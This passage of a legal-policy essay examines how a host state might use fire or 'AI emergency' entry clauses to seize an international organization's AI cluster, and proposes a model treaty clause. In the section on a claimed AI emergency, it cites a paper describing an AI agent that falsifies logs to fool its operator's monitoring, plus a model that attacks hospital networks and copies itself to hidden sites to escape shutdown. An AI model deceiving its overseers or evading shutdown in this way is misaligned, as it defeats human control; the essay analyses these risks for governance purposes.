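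Anyone who controls the power equipment can stop a cluster within minutes. A host may not stop it just by disconnecting the grid from outside, because the generators can keep a data centre running while they have fuel. Officials would probably have to enter the site to stop the machines at once against the organization's wishes. They would need no passwords and very little skill. After a sudden power cut, a training run usually loses only the work done since it last saved its progress.

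Physical access also makes it easy to cause damage, some of which may be unavoidable. Workers at Daejeon were still cleaning dust from storage equipment three weeks after the fire. The fire also destroyed an 858-terabyte drive of government officials' files that had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* (2025). If an organization kept the only copy of a model in one building, a fire or a hostile official could destroy it.

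The hardware would be valuable to a host that seized it, even without any passwords. The host could probably erase many of the machines, install its own software and train its own models on them. This would take time and experienced engineers, but a country with a strong AI industry would have both.

Running the organization's own models is harder. It requires login credentials, the keys to any encrypted files, and people who know how the system is set up. At Daejeon the lawful owner had full access and about 300 officials and 1,000 contract workers across the Service, but restoring everything still took 95 days. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because the fire had destroyed equipment and the centre ran hundreds of different systems, some of them old. An intact AI cluster might be running again within days if its engineers cooperated, so the host would have a strong reason to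 pressure them, particularly those who were its own citizens.

If the model's weights are encrypted and the keys are kept somewhere else, a stolen storage drive is of little use by itself. But researchers with physical access have repeatedly defeated the hardware protections meant to keep data secret on running machines, so these protections are better at slowing down a skilled intruder than at stopping one. A fire crew that leaves the same night is therefore much less of a threat to the weights than a host that occupies the building for several weeks with its own specialists inside.

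## Could a host use an emergency to take over an AI cluster?

A host could lawfully send a fire crew into an AI cluster during a fire, and some clauses would also allow this for a false alarm. None of the clauses compared earlier would let the host keep the cluster. The danger is that officials enter lawfully and then stay, while the staff are outside and the other member states still think it is an ordinary fire.

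### A hypothetical fire

In a hypothetical case, an international organization runs 100,000 AI chips in ten halls on inviolable premises. At 02:10 a smoke detector goes off in a battery room beside one of the halls and alerts the local fire service. At 02:12 the dispatcher phones the duty officer, who has authority to consent to entry, but gets no answer. A fire crew enters at 02:20 with four officials from the interior ministry. The crew finds a battery in thermal runaway, sends the night staff out, cuts the power to two halls and has the fire out by 05:00. Seventy-two hours after the entry, the crew has gone, but thirty officials are still inside and refuse to let the engineers back in. They say that the building may be unsafe and that they are still looking for the cause of the fire.

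| Rule | Is the crew's entry at 02:20 lawful? | When does the host's breach begin? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow clause (Iran–US Claims Tribunal) | Yes, if the dispatcher kept trying to get consent | When people stay whom the fire no longer requires | Telephone records |
| Imminence clause without a contact condition (Bonn) | Yes, even if the alarm is false | The same point | The information the authorities had at 02:20 |
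| Crime-pursuit clause (Monterotondo) | Yes | Possibly not until officials seize equipment or take control | The prosecutors' file |
| Silence (New York) | No, though necessity probably excuses it | At 02:20, with the excuse ending when the danger does | Temperature and gas readings |

The four ministry officials are harder to justify than the crew under any of these rules. Presumed consent covers people who deal with the danger, so if the crew does not need the officials, their entry is itself a breach. Gate video and the crew list would show who they were. A host could avoid this problem by calling them electrical safety advisers, in which case their qualifications would matter too.

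Under the narrow clause, whether the crew itself may enter depends on whether the dispatcher can reach the duty officer by phone and get consent. One unanswered call is weak evidence that consent was impossible to obtain, but a dispatcher who kept calling for eight minutes while a battery burned has done about as much as anyone could ask. If the duty officer had answered and refused, the crew would have had to wait outside.

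Under the clause that ECMWF accepted for Bonn, the authorities would not legally have needed the 02:12 call. A smoke alarm gives them reasonable cause to believe that there is a fire, which is enough for them to enter. They could also have entered without an alarm, for example on a tip that someone had tampered with the batteries. Of the three clauses, this one makes it easiest for a host to choose when to enter.

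The crime-pursuit clause is section 7(b) of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's *Agreement between the Government of the Italian Republic*, which covers the laboratory's site at Monterotondo. It matters most after 05:00, when the fire no longer gives most people a reason to be there. If prosecutors open an arson case, the agreement presumes consent to entry for the investigation. An accidental fire fits less well, because the clause excludes the organization's official activity, which arguably includes charging the cluster's batteries. The host would therefore have a motive to say it suspected arson, and the date and contents of the prosecutors' file would help show whether it did. Even in a genuine investigation, police could photograph the burnt battery room but not decide which machines restart, because the agreement places the site under the laboratory's authority and gives the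 laboratory the exclusive right to decide on the management and operation of its programme.

If the agreement doesn't address emergency entry, the crew breaches it by entering unless the organization has given standing consent. A plea of necessity would probably succeed for the first few hours, because nobody answered the phone and there were staff inside. The national government could not blame an overzealous local fire chief for what followed. Section 25 of the agreement between the United Nations and the United States gives the federal government ultimate responsibility for obligations that fall on state and local authorities.

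After 05:00 the fire service can reasonably keep watch on the battery room, perhaps for a day or more, because damaged batteries can reignite. That risk does not justify holding the nine halls that were never near the fire. By hour 72 the host is in breach under the narrow clause and the Bonn clause, and also if the agreement says nothing about emergency entry. Under the crime-pursuit clause the investigators' presence might still be lawful, but locking out the engineers would not be.

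The organization can produce much of the evidence itself. It could write to the host every few hours to ask which rooms are still dangerous and what measurements show this. A host acting in good faith can answer in a sentence, and repeated vague replies would count against the host later. The organization should also store copies of its camera footage, door logs and equipment serial numbers outside the country before any emergency begins.

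A host that wanted the cluster would probably do better to occupy the building and keep the power on than to carry the chips away. At 72 to a rack, a common design, the chips would fill nearly 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. To empty the building in 72 hours, the host would have to move a rack about every three minutes. Loss of possession therefore deserves more attention from drafters than theft of hardware.

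### A claimed AI emergency

Suppose instead that the host's cyber security agency reports at 02:10 that the cluster is breaking into hospital networks. The duty officer replies at 02:12 that the monitoring shows nothing unusual. Officials enter at 02:20 to cut the power.

The narrow clause would not cover this entry. An attack on hospitals might be a disaster, but the officials had reached someone who could consent and did not get consent. The Bonn clause probably would not cover it either, because it requires the accident to be at the premises. But if a model has escaped its operators' control, the host can argue that the loss of control is itself the accident and is happening in the machine halls.

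The host would have difficulty using the Monterotondo clause, even though it seems the most helpful one because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime. Prosecutors need a human suspect, and the exclusion for official activity is again a problem. Running the model is the organization's official activity, but attacking hospitals is not, and the clause does not indicate which description applies. If the agreement does not cover emergency entry, the host can only plead necessity, and must show that entry was the only way to stop the attack.

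*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on American law, sets out the alternatives as six escalating steps: (1) detection and monitoring, (2) revoking the system's network access and credentials, (3) shutting down the model, (4) having the operator shut down the data centre, (5) compelling internet providers to disconnect it, and (6) cutting it off from the electricity grid. The organization itself could take the first four. A host that sent officials in before asking for any of those four would have a weak case, and its case would improve each time the organization refused.

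The same paper describes a danger that strengthens the host's case for entry. In its example, an AI agent gives its operator falsified logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A duty engineer's report of normal readings is therefore less reliable than it would be in a fire, because the system under suspicion may have falsified the readings.

A short test could settle part of the argument. The organization's own engineers could disconnect the cluster from outside networks for an hour while both sides watched the hospitals. If the attack stopped, the host would have been right about the source. If it continued, the traffic would be coming from somewhere else, and cutting the cluster's power would not stop it. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies could be working at smaller, less visible sites. The test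 would interrupt service for an hour, and refusing it would look bad.

An AI emergency also has no obvious end. People can see when a fire is out, but a government could claim that a model remains dangerous for as long as its weights exist. If the clause covered such emergencies without a time limit, the host could keep using that claim to justify staying. AI emergencies therefore need a separate procedure in which the organization's staff disconnect the cluster while host officials stay outside.

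### Orders to shut down data centres and AI systems

Several legislative proposals in 2026 would let governments order shutdowns, and a host might cite such a law instead of an emergency-entry clause. The main American example is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

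The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could order the operator to restrict the system or shut it down, in proportion to the incident. The operator would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. An operator could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

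An internationally owned cluster might fall outside the bill. The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would exceed that amount in three weeks. But the bill applies only if the operator also offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and it exempts purely non-commercial use. An organization that member states funded for their own research would probably be exempt, while one that sold access to its models might not be. The Secretary would have to revise the definitions every year.

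The British proposal would give officials more power on site. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) was proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June. It would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, on reasonable grounds to believe that the system was compromising other networks and posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular exercises. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules or might be about to, officials could close the premises and turn systems off. On this wording, a missed exercise might be enough to let officials close the premises, although the regulations could set a stricter test.

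Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for a similar power in September 2026. The government tabled its own amendment in October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding AI security incidents and preventing repeats. In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

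If these powers became law, officials would still need consent to enter inviolable premises, whether to inspect a site or close it. The organization's immunity from legal process would be an obstacle to a fine. Under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state also cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

Domestic courts might still enforce a later statute over an earlier treaty if the legislature clearly intended the statute to prevail. In the 1988 case about the Palestine Liberation Organization's office in New York, Judge Palmieri did not apply the Anti-Terrorism Act to the office because he found no clear intention by Congress to override the headquarters agreement. Neither Sobel's clause nor the American bill mentions international organizations, so a court could easily read an exception for them into either. The founders of an AI organization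 should still ask the host to write the exception into its law.

The host can act more freely against those who deal with the organization than against the organization itself. Amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister forbid providers of essential services from using a particular supplier's goods or services if doing so could endanger national security. Without entering the organization's premises, a host with that power could order its hospitals and power companies to stop using the organization's models. This would contain some AI emergencies, and the other members would struggle to call it a seizure.

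Cutting off the electricity is a less promising method. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities could not at present lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. They also report that backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases after they lost their grid connection. They expect a forced shutdown to go through the courts, but a host mostly can't use the courts against an operator that is immune from legal process. A host with a real AI emergency would therefore have fewer lawful options against an international organization than against a company. Founders who offer the host no procedure for such an emergency give it a reason to stretch the fire clause.

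### Whether a clause helps a host that plans a takeover

One view is that an emergency-entry clause gives a host cover for a takeover in the first hours. An alarm empties the building, which an openly hostile raid might not, and guards unlock doors for firefighters. Local police who might hesitate to storm an international organization will hold a cordon around a burning one. Most importantly, the other members wait. Under MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, the founders' leaders would have kill switches, but a leader who believes the fire service is handling the emergency is unlikely to destroy months of work.

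A fire crew also has legitimate reasons to cut the power, which might also shut off the cameras and the network connection that a remote kill switch needs. The host could thus disable the organization's defences without looking suspicious.

The opposing view is that the clause adds little, because a government prepared to break the treaty can enter without one. The officials who forced their way into UN premises in the 1950s apparently claimed no emergency, and in 1988 the United States announced that it would close the Palestinian office regardless of what the headquarters agreement required. A host that respects the treaty will leave once the emergency ends, because no clause lets it stay.

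The second view is more accurate for a narrow clause. The host would get almost all its cover from the fire itself, because an organization with no emergency-entry clause would also invite the crew in, and its guards and member states would react in the same way. The clause matters only if the organization cannot be reached or wants to refuse. A contact condition with a reliable duty officer makes the first case rare and preserves the right to refuse.

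This is less true of the Bonn and Monterotondo clauses. They give a host a legal argument it would not otherwise have for entering on its own information or its own suspicion of a crime, without the consent of an organization that is available to respond. The argument may be poor, but it only has to last until the host controls the building. Governments that want to avoid a quarrel with the host could use it as a reason to wait for more facts.

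### How quickly remedies work

An organization can protest within minutes if it has prepared the protest in advance. Section 20 of the New York agreement requires the two sides to agree on channels of communication, and lets the Secretary-General ask for a special American representative for liaison. An AI organization should have a similar contact who answers at night and can order officials out. A protest cannot compel anyone, but it starts the written record and pushes the host to commit to an explanation before it knows what the evidence will show.

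Arbitration is far slower. Under Section 21, each side names one arbitrator and the two choose a third. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. The section sets no deadline. It also does not provide for a host that declines to name its arbitrator, since the President can appoint only the third. The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, in the Chambre des Députés' text, lets the President make any missing appointment, but only after three months.

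In the dispute over the Palestinian office, the International Court of Justice hurried but still took 55 days, about eighteen times the 72 hours in the example. On 26 April 1988 it advised unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate. The opinion did not decide which side was right in the underlying dispute, and an advisory opinion does not bind the host. An AI organization outside the UN could not count on getting even an advisory opinion, because only UN organs and agencies authorised by the General Assembly can request one.

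The host's own courts may be quicker, and local officials usually obey them. Sobel's clause would let the High Court cancel the measures taken at a site and order compensation. But an organization that sues there accepts some risk to its immunity, and it would be asking the host's judges to overrule their own government on security during an apparent emergency.

Two changes to the treaty would help more than a faster tribunal. The parties could name an emergency arbitrator in advance, with power to give a binding order within 48 hours. Commercial arbitration has used emergency arbitrators for years, though they usually take several days. The parties could also agree on who holds the building while a dispute continues. Section 8 of the New York agreement already has an interim rule for disputed UN regulations. A similar rule on possession would require the host to leave the building before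 arguing its case.

### Safeguards and their cost to fire safety

Any rule that slows a dishonest host may also slow firefighters responding to a real emergency. Some possible safeguards against a takeover would barely reduce safety, and the organization should adopt those first.

The most worthwhile safeguard is a duty officer who can always be reached. The dispatcher can call the officer during the several minutes the crew needs to drive to the site, so the call delays no one. At Strasbourg, the first firefighters arrived 24 minutes after the alarm. However, the host may control the telephone network and could make the officer unreachable, so the agreement should name two channels, including one that the host does not run, such as a satellite link.

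Holding the decryption keys in several countries does not reduce fire safety. The safeguard works best if the machines need a fresh key every few hours and lock themselves without one. Cutting the network then protects the weights instead of disabling the kill switch, and no leader has to decide quickly whether a fire is genuine. However, work is lost whenever an ordinary fault breaks the connection, and the keys do not protect the chips.

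Automatic notice to members is almost as easy to arrange. The system should send a message only when someone enters, because governments would soon ignore messages triggered by every smoke alarm. The host must not be able to block these messages. The agreement on the Estonian data centre forbids any restriction on communications from the premises, and the Bonn agreement makes the office's official communications inviolable. A drafter should copy one of these provisions, because domestic law may allow the host to prevent disclosure. For example, the proposed British rules on suppliers would let a minister forbid the recipient of a direction from disclosing that it exists.

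A closed list of triggers excludes security worries and vague claims about a dangerous model as grounds for entry, but drafters cannot foresee every accident. A future site might use a coolant or battery that fails in a new way. Adding immediate danger to life as a trigger covers most of what a list of physical events would miss. It does not cover unforeseen danger to equipment alone, but the organization should bear that risk because the equipment is its own.

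Escorts and recording are useful, but emergency entry must not depend on them. For example, a crew must not wait for an escort who has no breathing apparatus. Fixed cameras that send their pictures abroad provide most of the monitoring, along with helmet cameras on the firefighters if the host agrees. The organization could also train a few night staff to use breathing apparatus so that an escort can usually go in.

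An on-site fire brigade is the most expensive of these safeguards and the only one that would clearly make the site safer. Keeping four firefighters on duty around the clock takes a staff of about twenty. Those on duty could reach a small fire within a minute or two and meet the outside crew at the gate. They could also take over the watch on damaged batteries, which would remove the host's best reason for staying. But they could not fight a large battery fire alone, and a proud or secretive brigade might call for help too late, so the alarm should go to the public fire service at the same time as to the brigade.

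A ban on removing equipment would be dangerous without an exception for batteries and anything else that could catch fire again. A 24-hour deadline for responders to leave could be too short. At Daejeon, they took the last burnt batteries off the site about 25 hours after the fire began. A limit of 36 hours would have covered both that fire and the one at Strasbourg. If responders need longer, they can ask for the organization's express consent, which it would have good reason to give while its building is still smouldering.

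### A model clause

The following text combines these safeguards. It presupposes separate articles on property immunity and possession, and another on AI emergencies.

> 1. The fire service and the people it needs may presume the Director's consent to enter if the duty officer has not answered on either agreed channel within three minutes and they have reasonable cause, on facts they record at the time, to believe that a fire, explosion, flood, toxic release or structural failure on the premises, or an immediate danger to life, requires prompt action inside.
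> 2. A refusal bars entry, except to save life.
> 3. Responders shall do only what the danger requires. They shall not read, copy or operate any computer, and shall remove only objects that are themselves dangerous.
> 4. Presumed consent ends when the danger ends, and no later than 36 hours after entry.
> 5. The organization shall immediately notify all members of any entry, and the host shall not hinder the notice.
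> 6. The behaviour of an AI system is not in itself a danger under this article.

The wording "the fire service and the people it needs" covers paramedics, a bomb squad or an electrician. It excludes the four ministry officials in the example unless the fire service can explain why it needed them.

"Reasonable cause" protects a crew that answers a false alarm. The phrase "on facts they record at the time" prevents the host from assembling its reasons later. A dispatcher's log would meet this requirement. The clause omits "about to occur", so a forecast of an emergency does not justify entry. A gas leak that has not yet exploded still qualifies because the release has already happened.

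"Either agreed channel" requires the dispatcher to try both. Three minutes is short enough to pass while the crew is on the road.

Paragraph 2 lets the organization refuse entry when only its own property is at risk, but not when someone's life is. The exception for danger to life covers neighbours as well as staff, so the Director could not keep a fire crew out while a fire spread towards a block of flats. A dishonest host could claim that someone was trapped inside, but the claim would justify only a search for that person, and an accurate list of who is on site would usually disprove it.

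The first sentence of paragraph 3 allows responders to cut the power, break doors and soak machines, all of which a real fire may require. The word "operate" rules out logging in, but it should not prevent anyone from pressing an emergency stop button, and the parties could record that understanding when they sign. The exception for dangerous objects covers a damaged battery but would not cover an undamaged storage drive, even if investigators wanted to search it.

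The 36 hours in paragraph 4 are a maximum. In the example, the right to be in the undamaged halls would have ended much earlier, and by 14:20 on the second afternoon nobody could have relied on presumed consent to be anywhere on the site. After that, the organization could have proved a breach with a time-stamped photograph, without having to settle any dispute about the batteries.

Paragraph 5 makes the organization responsible for sending the notice, because a host with something to hide would send it late. An automatic system should send it, since the staff may have evacuated the building.

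Paragraph 6 leaves AI emergencies to a separate article. Under that article, the host could ask the organization to disconnect a named system, and the organization's staff would have to do so within, say, thirty minutes. The system would stay disconnected for up to 48 hours while engineers from several member states examined the evidence, and would come back online unless they confirmed the danger. A host could abuse this by making one request after another, so a second request should need new evidence. The words "in itself" mean that the crew may still enter if a model's behaviour causes a physical emergency. For example, if a model disables the cooling and a hall catches fire, the crew may enter because of the fire.
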